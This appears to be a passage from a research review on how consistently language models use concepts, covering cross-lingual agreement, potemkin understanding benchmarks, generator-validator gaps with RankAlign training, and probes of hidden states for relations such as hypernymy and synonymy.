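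Not all of these differences are contradictions. On one set of factual questions, GPT-3.5's result changed for 21.8%, but it was right on only 9.1% before paraphrasing and 6.8% afterwards by majority vote, so at most 15.9% can have switched between right and not right. The rest of the changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer, and declining to answer is not a contradiction. The scoring also misses some contradictions, because it treats two different wrong answers as the same result.

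### Agreement between languages in 2026

Switching languages still changes many models' answers. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) calls the factual answers of four models from 2025, including Llama 4 Maverick, "systematically unstable" across languages. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that when models were asked the same trivia questions in six languages, larger models were more accurate, but several still did noticeably better in some languages than in others.

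Stronger commercial models can be much more consistent. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put questions from Swiss popular votes to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4, since superseded, gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of votes, a Claude model on 93.8%, and a Mistral model on 50.0%. The questions concern policy choices, so the results measure how consistent a model's preferences are across languages, not its factual answers.

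Grok and Qwen each gave the same answer in all four languages on 83.3% of votes, but Grok answered "no" to most questions in every language. Random answers with Grok's proportions of "yes" and "no" would match in all four languages about 61% of the time, compared with about 12% with Qwen's proportions. Qwen's score is therefore better evidence that the meaning of the question determined the answer.

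In a narrower test, *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) compared the models' answers to 15 questions about bird flu. Average similarity was between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the researchers repeated a prompt or rephrased it. For GPT-5, rephrased prompts produced slightly more similar answers than repeated ones on 13 of the questions. But a long answer can remain similar overall even if one claim is reversed.

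### From a description to a name

A definition is a long substitute for a word, so a model that grasps a concept should be able to get from one to the other. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested this with a reverse dictionary, in which the model reads a description such as "A domesticated descendant of the wolf" and has to produce "dog". (This Xu is not the one who studied models' resistance to pressure.)

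Researchers gave 15 open models a few examples of descriptions paired with names, then asked them to name objects in a database of 1,854 from their descriptions. An answer had to match the object's name or a listed synonym exactly. Accuracy levelled off after 12 to 24 examples. On a separate set of 200 descriptions written by people, Llama-2-13B got 74% right, compared with 43% for an earlier model trained specifically for the task.

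Completely scrambling the words of the descriptions lowered performance by only 18%. Much of that performance may therefore depend on individual words. For example, "domesticated" and "wolf" suggest a dog in any order.

Models that did well at naming objects also did well on eight tests of reasoning and common sense. Naming scores were not linked to scores on two grammar tests, and Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the link with reasoning isn't simply due to strong models being good at everything. That argument is weak because nearly all the models had similar grammar scores, so a link would have been hard to detect. Larger models were also better at naming objects, so size may account for some of the link with reasoning.

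The researchers then used the description–word pairs as examples before a different task, such as naming items someone might forget in a hotel room. With these examples, Llama-2-13B's answers became more like people's. Without them, its answers tended to be wordy, so the model may have learned mainly to answer briefly.

A later study by an overlapping team, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), found that Llama-3-70B named 79.5% of the objects correctly after one example and 89.5% after 24. Results were similar with different descriptions of the same concept. Comparing descriptions is closer to a test of substitution, since the model should answer "moon" to both "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky".

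### Training on text with invented synonyms

Tests on finished models cannot show how having several words for one thing affects learning. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) trained small models from scratch on recipes or children's stories in which each invented word replaced two real ones. Some invented words merged unrelated meanings, such as "structalade" for "structure" and "marmalade". Others acted as a more general term, such as "papango" for "mango" and "papaya".

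In one version of the text, the invented word replaced both original words everywhere. In another, it replaced them only half the time, so "marmalade" still appeared as a synonym for one meaning of "structalade", and "mango" still appeared as a more specific term than "papango".

Full replacement made the models better at predicting the next token, mainly because the text had a less varied vocabulary. Half replacement made no significant difference overall, but the models did worse on passages with "structalade"-type words or their originals than on other passages. For both types of invented word, the models did worse on the relevant passages when the originals remained in the text.

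This suggests that a synonym can make both words harder to learn, perhaps because each appears in only some of the relevant sentences. But replacing the original words half the time also makes them half as common, which could lower performance by itself. The experiment also has no pure synonyms, since "structalade" means "marmalade" only some of the time. An invented word that replaced only "marmalade" would be a better test.

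The researchers also compared hidden states at the end of sentences such as "This is another structalade, like the other marmalade". Mentioning marmalade moved the hidden states in the model's middle layers closer to those for a sentence about marmalade alone. Mentioning a mango in a sentence about a "papango" did not cause a similar shift. The model may not give the general term a more specific meaning, or "mango" and "papango" may already be too similar for a shift to show.

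### What stable answers would prove

A model that gives the right answer in English and German may have learned it separately from texts in each language. The same wrong answer in both, such as Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco, is harder to explain this way and probably has a common source. Ohmer and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was always more consistent when its English answer was right, which suggests that separate learning produced some of its agreement. The model also tended to do better when the language matched the subject. Its accuracy on Dutch writers, for example, was almost 4 points higher in Dutch than its average across languages.

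*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) separates consistency from accuracy by sorting pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is right. If a question has only one right answer, two right answers always agree and a right answer never agrees with a wrong one, so only pairs of wrong answers can show consistency beyond what accuracy implies.

*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) instead measures how many of a model's right English answers remain right in another language, so that a model gets no credit for repeating its errors. This suits fact-checkers, who need true answers in every language, but it leaves out mistakes that the model makes in both languages, which are the most informative about whether it uses the same concepts in both. Those mistakes are informative only when many wrong answers are possible, because two wrong answers to a true/false question always match.

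A model can also pass a substitution test by ignoring the word that changed. To rule this out, a researcher can swap in a word that should alter the answer, such as "dry" for "wet", and check that the answer changes. Even with this control, stable answers would show only that a model treats two expressions alike. It might treat "physician" and "doctor" as interchangeable and still deny that either is a kind of medical worker.

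## Defining a concept, using it, and judging its use

A model that treats "physician" and "doctor" as interchangeable may still be unable to use the concept in other tasks. Researchers can check this by giving a model several tasks that involve the same concept. Someone who can explain what a haiku is should also be able to write one, complete an unfinished one, and tell haikus from other short poems. If a model succeeds at one of these tasks and fails at another, it has an inconsistency that a single type of question would not reveal.

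*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when the researchers asked it to write in that scheme, the words it produced did not rhyme. When they asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly said no.

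The researchers argue that no person would give this combination of answers. They call such failures "potemkins", after Potemkin villages, which were elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

### Why an exam for people may not work for models

An exam can include only a few of the possible questions about a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few are enough to test people's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a question or two will reveal it.

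Their framework starts with all the strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that assigns 1 to each string it treats as valid and 0 to every other string. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. Let *H* be the set of all interpretations that people might have, including mistaken ones. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions for which *f*\* is the only member of *H* that yields the correct answer to every question. A person who answers all of them correctly must therefore understand the concept.

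The table shows an invented case in which people can misunderstand haikus in only two ways. Each cell shows whether the poem counts as a haiku under a given interpretation.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 4-4-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | no |
| Person who expects 5-8-5 | no | yes | no |
| Person who accepts any three lines | yes | yes | yes |
| Model | yes | no | yes |

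The 5-8-5 poem alone forms a keystone set, because a person who rejects it must have interpreted the concept correctly. The model also rejects it, but then wrongly accepts the 4-4-4 poem. That makes the 4-4-4 poem a potemkin, a question the model gets wrong even though it answered the keystone set correctly.

Let *M* be the set of interpretations that models might have. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are a valid test of models if *M* = *H*. This condition is stricter than necessary, since the test is also valid if models merely have no misunderstandings that people lack. Passing an exam designed for people therefore shows that a model understands the concept only if the mistakes it might make are like the ones people might make.

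### The benchmark

The researchers used definitions as their keystones. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku and slant rhyme; 9 ideas from game theory, such as Pareto optimality; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025, all since superseded, defined each concept and then used it in three ways:

- **Classifying:** The model decided whether an example was a true instance of the concept.
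- **Generating:** It produced an instance that met extra conditions, such as a slant rhyme about friendship that includes dialogue and the word "gravity".
- **Editing:** It changed an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate is the share of questions about using a concept that a model got wrong after defining it correctly. For classification, where guessing would get half the answers right, the researchers doubled this share so that guessing would give a rate of 1. The table also gives the error rate before doubling.

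| Model | Classifying | Classifying, raw error | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27.0% | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.57 | 28.5% | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 0.66 | 33.0% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
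| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The models classified 72.5% of the examples correctly, while 60% of what they generated or edited was right. Classification looks like the worst task only because its error rate is doubled.

Results also varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. When models wrote examples of psychological biases, they failed at most 27% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never failed. But when they classified posts from a Reddit forum for the same biases, their raw error was 31% to 41%. A majority vote of three psychologists determined the correct answers. Experts can reasonably disagree about whether a post shows a bias such as the spotlight effect (overestimating how much others notice you), so some of these errors may be differences of opinion.

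In game theory, generating examples was the harder task, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed at it for every concept they had defined correctly. Some prompts asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers, so a model could understand Pareto optimality and still make a mistake with the numbers. Game theory supplied 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall editing rate of 0.40 mostly reflects its nine concepts.

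*KLEAR* (2026), a Korean question set, shows how much task difficulty can matter. It includes groups of questions that require the same knowledge at three levels of application. Failures to apply knowledge made up 37.3% of three Korean models' errors at the lowest level and 76.9% at the highest. Supplying the knowledge fixed most errors at the middle level but left more unfixed at the highest. A fair comparison between defining and using a concept would therefore need tasks of similar difficulty.

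### Judging their own examples

A model might misuse a concept because it consistently applies a slightly wrong idea of it. To check for this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five true and five false instances of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed the model each instance and asked whether it was a true instance of the concept. The incoherence score is twice the share of instances where the model's judgement did not match what it had been asked to produce.

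For example, a model that consistently treats haikus as having a 5-8-5 pattern would score 0, although its haikus would all be wrong. A model that accepts every instance would score 1, because it would accept all the false ones. GPT-4o's score of 0.64 means that it contradicted itself in 32% of cases. Two reasoning models, o3-mini (0.03) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.04), did so in 1.5% and 2% of cases.

The researchers then designed an automated test that does not need people to label the answers:

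1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question from MMLU.
2. If it answers correctly, they have it write five more questions about the same concept.
3. It answers each new question, then rewrites the answer to include a subtle error.
4. In separate prompts, it grades both versions.

The model should accept its original answers and reject the altered ones. On average, 31% of grades differed from this expectation. The score is twice that share, so it averaged 0.62.

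Mancoridis and colleagues call the score a lower bound on the true potemkin rate. They reason that if the model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade was wrong, and both count as misunderstanding. If the model accepts a wrong answer, the test misses the error, so the true rate must be higher.

In the published example, Claude wrote a question about two people, where one person's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, but did not accept that answer when grading it.

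The reasoning is less secure for the altered answers. If the model tries to add an error but the answer stays correct, the model is right to accept it, yet the test counts this as a potemkin. The model may also miss a subtle error because it proofreads poorly. A model that approved every answer would score 1 even if all its original answers were right. Since the published score combines both kinds of answer, Gemini 2.0 Flash's 0.86 could come mostly from approving altered answers.

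| Model | Incoherence | Automated lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Overall | 0.22 | 0.62 |

Across the nine models, the two scores have a correlation of about −0.5. If both measured the same confusion about concepts, they should rise and fall together. With so few models, the correlation is weak evidence that one score falls as the other rises, but it doesn't support the idea that the scores have a common cause. A simpler explanation is that spotting a subtle error in a long answer and recognizing a slant rhyme are different skills.

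### People and random slips

The claim that people would not fail in this way is central to the paper, but the researchers did not test people. They give selected examples of mistakes that they think someone who understood the concept would not make. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, points out that students often memorize definitions they cannot apply. It also objects to the doubled scores, but its table wrongly halves the generating and editing rates, which the paper had not doubled. The reply's author still expects that people would fail less often than the models did.

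A model's ability to define a term correctly is also weak evidence that it can recognize an incorrect definition. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports 69 falsified definitions that every tested model accepted. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one other model rejected. One such definition had a standby component taking over when a failure occurs, but omitted that the failure must be in the primary component.

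Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter initial test that required models to classify examples correctly as well as define the concept. Models that passed did only modestly better on ten further questions about the concept than when only a correct definition was required.

But the framework assumes that a model has one fixed answer to every question. If a model understands haikus but miscounts syllables once, its answers no longer match *f*\*, so it counts as misunderstanding the concept. Occasional slips can look like confusion here, as they can with the yes/no clusters. Rare slips cannot explain a raw classification error of 27.5%, but they make it hard to say how much of that error comes from misunderstanding. Asking the same question several times would help tell the two apart, because a misunderstanding should produce the same mistake each time.

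### A similar test with newer models

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) applied the design to ARC, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. The usual task is to apply the rule to a new grid. They added five more tasks: writing the rule as a computer program, classifying examples, creating an example, repairing a faulty one, and working backwards from an output to an input.

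The table gives results for 400 public puzzles. The last two columns, based on counts from the paper, show how often a model failed after writing a program that passed the puzzle's own examples.

| Model | Usual task right | All five other tasks right | Classification errors after a correct program | Creation errors after a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 2.8% | 17.7% |
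| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 4.6% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 17.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 16.6% | 22.4% |

These error rates are well below those in the 2025 benchmark, though grid puzzles are not comparable with sonnets. The models have also probably trained on the public puzzles. On 50 new puzzles, when the models had written a correct program, they still made errors in 19% of classifications and 40% of creations, pooled across all five models. They wrote few correct programs, so these figures are rough.

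Beger and colleagues also report that when a model's program was correct but its answer to another task was wrong, the program and the answer agreed in only 21.1% of cases on the public puzzles. They take this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But the figure is low largely because of how they selected the cases. A correct program must disagree with a wrong answer, so the two can agree only if the program contains an error that the original examples did not reveal. The error rates in the table are therefore a better indication of how often models fail to use a rule they have stated.

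The study also allows a direct comparison between slips and failures specific to one task. The researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had passed all five tasks. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each task once, and in 20.2% when given a single task five times. Without the example-creation task, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. For puzzles the model can already solve, most failures seem to be slips that repeating one task would also expose.

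Results also differ for other kinds of knowledge. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared questions about what people in a story think with questions that require applying that knowledge. The gap between scores on the two kinds of question varied across tests, and on one test a Qwen model scored 7.3 points higher on the applied questions.

The best models of late 2026 can reliably apply a definition when the prompt states it. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested models on 1,244 items whose prompts gave familiar words new meanings. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning in 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra in 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in only 63.0%. The test does not show whether the models can also apply definitions they have to recall, as in the 2025 benchmark.

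### Producing an answer and accepting it

Researchers can also compare two uses of a concept by asking a model to complete "A robin is a kind of ___" and then asking it "Is a robin a bird?" They call the model the generator when it completes the sentence and the validator when it answers the question. The generator-validator gap is any disagreement between its two answers.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured how often a model accepts its own answer when asked whether that answer is right. They then trained models on examples where the answer and the judgment agreed. Their measure covers only the answers a model would give, so it misses disagreements about less likely ones.

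*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's yes-or-no judgements with its sentence completions across a whole set of candidate answers. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from 2024, answered "yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but "mammal" was an unlikely completion of "A poodle is a kind of". Conversely, "fruit" was its most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of", but it answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

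To measure the gap, they convert each probability to log-odds. The generator's score is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of a word as a completion. If the model splits a word into several tokens, they use only the first. The validator's score is log(*P*("yes")/*P*("no")). They measure consistency by the Pearson correlation between the two scores, which is 1 when the scores lie on a rising straight line and near 0 when they have no linear relationship.

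Here are four candidate completions of "A robin is a kind of ___" from an invented model.

| Word | Probability as a completion | Generator score | Probability of "yes" | Validator score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| animal | 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| vertebrate | 0.01 | −4.60 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| fish | 0.002 | −6.21 | 0.05 | −2.94 |

"Animal" is the model's second most likely completion, but the model answers "no" when asked whether a robin is an animal. The 2023 measure would miss this inconsistency because the model accepts its top answer, "bird". The correlation across all four words is 0.67. If the probability of "yes" for "animal" rose to 0.90, the correlation would be 0.88.

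Even a correlation of 0.67 overstates the agreement, because "fish" scores low on both measures and "bird" scores high on both. Among the three true answers, the correlation is only 0.19. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore also report correlations separately for right and wrong answers. For Gemma-2-2B's kind-of judgements, the overall correlation was 0.76, but it was 0.55 among right answers and 0.45 among wrong ones.

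A high correlation can also hide a contradiction that the simpler measure would reveal, because a model can put candidates in a sensible order and still answer "no" to nearly all of them. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, had a correlation of 0.79 on kind-of relations but accepted its own top answer only 5% of the time.

### Training the validator to follow the generator

RankAlign is a training method that makes the validator's ranking of answers match the generator's. It uses pairs of answers whose generator probabilities are far enough apart. If *a* is the validator's probability of "yes" for the answer the generator prefers, and *b* is its probability for the other answer, the loss for the pair is

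−log σ(β(log *a* − log *b*))

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference. When β is 1, the loss simplifies to −log(*a*/(*a* + *b*)).

In the robin example, the generator ranks "animal" above "vertebrate", but the validator gives "animal" a probability of 0.30 and "vertebrate" 0.80, so the loss is 1.30. Raising the probability for "animal" to 0.90 would reduce the loss to 0.64. Lowering the probability for "vertebrate" to 0.10 would reduce it further, to 0.29, but the model would then reject two true statements. This can happen because the loss compares the two probabilities without taking into account whether the answers are true.

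The researchers trained and tested three small models, with 2 or 3 billion parameters, on four tasks. One task used kind-of pairs, such as bee and insect, from the earlier study of whether robins are "daxable". In the lexical-substitution task, the model judges whether one word can replace another in a particular sentence, which tests synonymy in context. The other two tasks were predicting the last word of a passage and answering trivia questions.

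RankAlign raised the correlation by an average of 31.8 points, where 100 is a perfect correlation. The table shows results before and after training on each task. Validator performance is the AUROC for the first two tasks and the share of right answers accepted for the other two, which included no wrong answers. For generator accuracy, a word counts as the model's answer if it is among the 100 most likely completions.

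| Task and model | Correlation | Validator performance | Generator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind-of, Gemma-2-2B | 76.4 → 94.2 | 97.0 → 93.5 | 83.7 → 83.8 |
| Substitution, Gemma-2-2B | 58.4 → 76.6 | 86.1 → 87.0 | 77.7 → 51.1 |
| Last word, Gemma-2-2B | 6.1 → 60.0 | 90.8 → 67.7 | 99.3 → 94.8 |
| Trivia, Gemma-2-2B | 19.4 → 56.8 | 63.7 → 39.8 | 88.6 → 44.5 |
| Trivia, Llama-3.2-3B | 13.0 → 70.0 | 100 → 5.0 | 86.8 → 86.0 |
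| Trivia, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.3 → 65.4 | 64.3 → 0.0 | 92.2 → 91.3 |

Training nearly closed the gap on kind-of relations, with little downside. When the researchers trained Gemma-2-2B on one set of words and tested it on an entirely different set, the correlation still rose from 75.9 to 93.3, so the model had not just memorized individual pairs. Training on kind-of relations also raised the substitution correlation by 13.4 points. But with a differently worded pair of prompts, including the completion "I love ___ and other", the kind-of correlation rose only from 68.4 to 80.3.

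The other tasks show that higher consistency can come with much lower accuracy. After trivia training, one Llama model accepted only 5% of the right answers, and the other accepted none. The correlation still rose because their validators ranked the answers more like their generators did than before training. The training data for this task contained only right answers, so the loss didn't penalize the models for rejecting all of them.

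The researchers also trained in the opposite direction, making the generator follow the validator. On Gemma-2-2B's kind-of relations, this raised the correlation less, to 87.1, but improved the generator's accuracy from 83.7% to 90.2%. The better direction may therefore depend on whether the aim is agreement or accuracy.

### Words that are true but rarely said

Even a perfectly consistent model should not generate every true answer with the same probability. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, give the example of "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". Both name the same condition, so a validator should accept both, but a generator can reasonably give the more common term a higher probability. Three of the four researchers had worked on RankAlign, whose correlation measure does not account for how common a term is.

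They imagine a rational agent that gives only answers it believes to be right when asked for a right answer, and only answers it believes to be wrong when asked for a wrong one. Let *V* be the probability that the agent considers an answer valid, *G* the probability that it gives this answer when asked for a right one, and *G*′ the probability when asked for a wrong one. They prove that

*V*/(1 − *V*) = (*G*/*G*′) × *r*

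where *r* reflects how readily the agent says the answer in each situation when it fits the request. If the answer is equally common in both situations, *r* is close to 1. The validator's log-odds should then match log *G* − log *G*′ instead of log *G* alone. The researchers also test a cheaper correction that subtracts the logarithm of the answer's probability without any question. They cannot check directly that *r* is close to 1 in real models.

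Applying the cheaper correction to the robin example changes the result considerably. Suppose the four words have these probabilities when there is no question.

| Word | Probability as a completion | Probability without a question | Ratio | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 0.50 | 0.00005 | 10,000 | 0.95 |
| vertebrate | 0.01 | 0.000002 | 5,000 | 0.80 |
| animal | 0.20 | 0.0002 | 1,000 | 0.30 |
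| fish | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 20 | 0.05 |

The ratios now rank the words in the same order as the validator, and the correlation between the corrected scores and the validator's log-odds is 0.96. Yet the model still answers "no" when asked whether a robin is an animal and "yes" when asked whether it is a vertebrate. A high correlation does not guarantee that a model's answers are true or logically consistent.

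Correcting for word frequency also helped in a real model, raising Gemma-2-9B's correlation on ten everyday categories from 31.5 to 50.0 without any training. Some of the gap had come from how common the words were. Rodriguez and colleagues then added the correction to the training method. The new method beat RankAlign by wide margins on some tests of following instructions and writing code, but its correlation on category membership was slightly lower, at 73.8 compared with RankAlign's 75.2 when both were used on Gemma-2-9B.

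A model can also score low on completion because it has trouble finding the word. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) describes models that could not produce a word from its definition but recognized it and could produce it after a small hint about its form. Failing to complete a sentence is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the concept.

However, the validator is not always more reliable than the generator. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models verified facts better than they generated them only after enough exposure to those facts in training. *UQ* (2025), which introduces a set of unsolved questions, reports that a model that is better at answering questions is not necessarily better at checking answers.

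## Reading conceptual relations from a model's hidden states

A model's completions can fail to show information the model has, as they did for poodles and mammals. Researchers can look for that information by training a probe on the model's hidden states. If the probe can identify a poodle as a kind of mammal from the hidden states for "poodle" and "mammal", the model may have encoded that relation. The difficulty is making sure that the information comes from the model and not from the probe's own training.

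### How a probe can learn the words and miss the relation

The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. Researchers train the probe by adjusting the weights until its outputs fit a set of labelled examples, then test it on new ones.

Conceptual relations hold between two words, which linear probes handle badly. Suppose researchers join the hidden states of two words into one long list. The total is then the sum of a part that depends only on the first word and a part that depends only on the second:

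total(A, B) = *f*(A) + *g*(B)

Therefore, total(robin, bird) + total(salmon, fish) = total(robin, fish) + total(salmon, bird). A probe that accepts the two true pairs must also accept at least one of the false pairs. It can still score well on a poorly designed test by learning that words such as "animal" are usually hypernyms, whatever word comes first.

A probe that can multiply numbers from the two words' hidden states does not have this limit, but it can also memorize more. After training on "robin, bird" and "sparrow, bird", it may accept "wren, bird" because it has learned what the hidden states of bird names look like, which would not help it with vehicles.

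To guard against this, researchers test the probe on words that don't appear in its training examples. They also train the same probe on random numbers in place of hidden states. Any success it then has comes from the labels, for instance because most pairs are unrelated, and researchers can subtract it from the real score. A third check gives the probe only one of the two words, which should reduce its accuracy to chance.

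Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is present. The model may never use it when answering a question.

### What BERT's hidden states showed in 2020

Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, showed how much a probe's results depend on which words are new to it. They paired nouns with nine categories, such as birds, vehicles and tools, and placed each word in a sentence from Wikipedia. They then trained a small neural network to predict from BERT's hidden states whether the second word was a hypernym of the first. Half of the pairs were false, and the false hypernyms resembled the true ones.

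| What the probe received | Only the hyponym new | Both words new |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's hidden states for both words | 92.8% | 58.5% |
| Older word vectors for both words | 62.5% | 58.2% |
| BERT's hidden state for the hypernym alone | 48.4% | 47.5% |

(A later summary by Cao and colleagues has the hypernym as the new word in the first condition, but it was the hyponym.)

The probe seemed to have found the kind-of relation when tested on familiar hypernyms, but on unfamiliar ones it did little better than guessing and no better than it did with older word vectors, which are the same in every sentence. The one-word check did not reveal this problem because the probe could have learned a separate detector for each category, such as birds or vehicles.

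The researchers conclude that BERT's hidden states contain no systematic kind-of relation that such a probe can find. But there were only nine categories, and the probe learned from even fewer when the researchers held some back for the test, so it may have had too few examples to find a general pattern even if BERT had one.

BERT's own completions were also uneven. Choosing among the nine categories, it completed "A car is a ___" with "vehicle" but "cars are ___" with "trees". It categorized 67.5% of the nouns correctly in the singular, 44.1% in the plural, and only 36.6% in both. For pairs that appear on Wikipedia in the exact form "X is a Y", its accuracy was 78.3%, which suggests it was partly recalling sentences.

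### Early tests of transitivity, synonymy and parts

Other early studies, which Cao and colleagues review, tested whether hidden states are consistent with the logic of each relation. Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021) trained a probe on 230,215 kind-of pairs and used its predictions to rebuild WordNet's hierarchy. Models that fill in missing words, like BERT, did better than models that read from left to right. Lin and Ng (2022) used about 4,000 pairs and a classifier that gives each new pair the label of the most similar pair in its training data. When the classifier recognized both links in a chain, it also recognized the pair at the two ends about 80% of the time.

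In both studies, the training data included indirect pairs, such as robin and animal, as well as direct ones. The probes were therefore trained on many conclusions of the kind that follow by transitivity. A stricter test would train them only on direct pairs.

Garcia (2021) examined synonymy by changing one word in a sentence. If BERT treats "coach" and "bus" as synonyms, its hidden state for "coach" in "we're going to the airport by coach" should be closer to the one for "bus" in the same sentence than to the one for "bicycle". This was true in fewer than half of the cases for BERT, but in more than half for older word vectors. Garcia suggests that BERT relies heavily on the surrounding words, which were identical in all three sentences.

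Proietti and Lenci (2025) looked for a single direction in Llama-2-7B that leads from any part to its whole, but they found one only within certain categories, such as vehicles and mammals.

### Six relations, with each word in its own sentence

Cao and colleagues built a stricter test and applied it to all six relations. Their probe gives a score to each relation *r* between a word *w* and a word *v*:

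*z*ᵣ = *e*_wᵀ *W*ᵣ *e*_v

Here *e*_w and *e*_v are the hidden states of the two words, and *W*ᵣ is a table of weights that the probe learns for the relation. The formula multiplies every number in one hidden state by every number in the other, weights each product, and adds up the results to give the relation's score. A further step converts the scores into probabilities for the six relations and a seventh answer, "unrelated".

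An example shows how this "bilinear" probe can capture the direction of a relation. Suppose the hidden state for "robin" is (1, 0) and the one for "bird" is (0, 1). Suppose also that the hypernymy table gives a weight of 1 to the product of the first word's first number and the second word's second number, and 0 to the other products. Then "robin, bird" scores 1 × 1 = 1, while "bird, robin" scores 0 × 0 = 0. A plain similarity measure would give both orders the same score.

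The words were nouns from SemCor, a set of 352 articles in older American English in which annotators had marked the WordNet sense of each word. The two words in a pair always came from different sentences. Cao and colleagues used separate vocabularies for training and testing, removed indirect pairs from the training data, and never included the same pair in both orders. The probe therefore had no examples of transitivity or reversal to learn from.

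They calculated three scores:

- **Predictability** measures how well the probe identifies a relation. It is the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases that the probe finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.
- **Directionality** is the share of pairs for which the probe gives the right relation and, when the words trade places, the right reverse relation.
- **Transitivity** is the F1 score on indirect kind-of pairs, which are between two and nine links apart in WordNet.

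They adjusted each score by subtracting the score of a probe trained on random vectors. The table shows predictability for three language models and for fastText, an older set of word vectors. ModernBERT is a successor to BERT, and LLaDA is a diffusion model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. The last column gives LLaMA's scores before subtraction.

| Relation | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA-8B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | LLaMA, before subtraction |
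|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Hyponymy | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Holonymy | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Meronymy | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Synonymy | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Antonymy | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

No relation reached 0.30. The probe was better at recognizing unrelated words than at telling the relations apart, and it did better on one-way relations than on synonymy and antonymy. Cao and colleagues see the result for synonymy as possible evidence against the long-standing idea in linguistics that we can learn what words mean purely from the words that appear around them.

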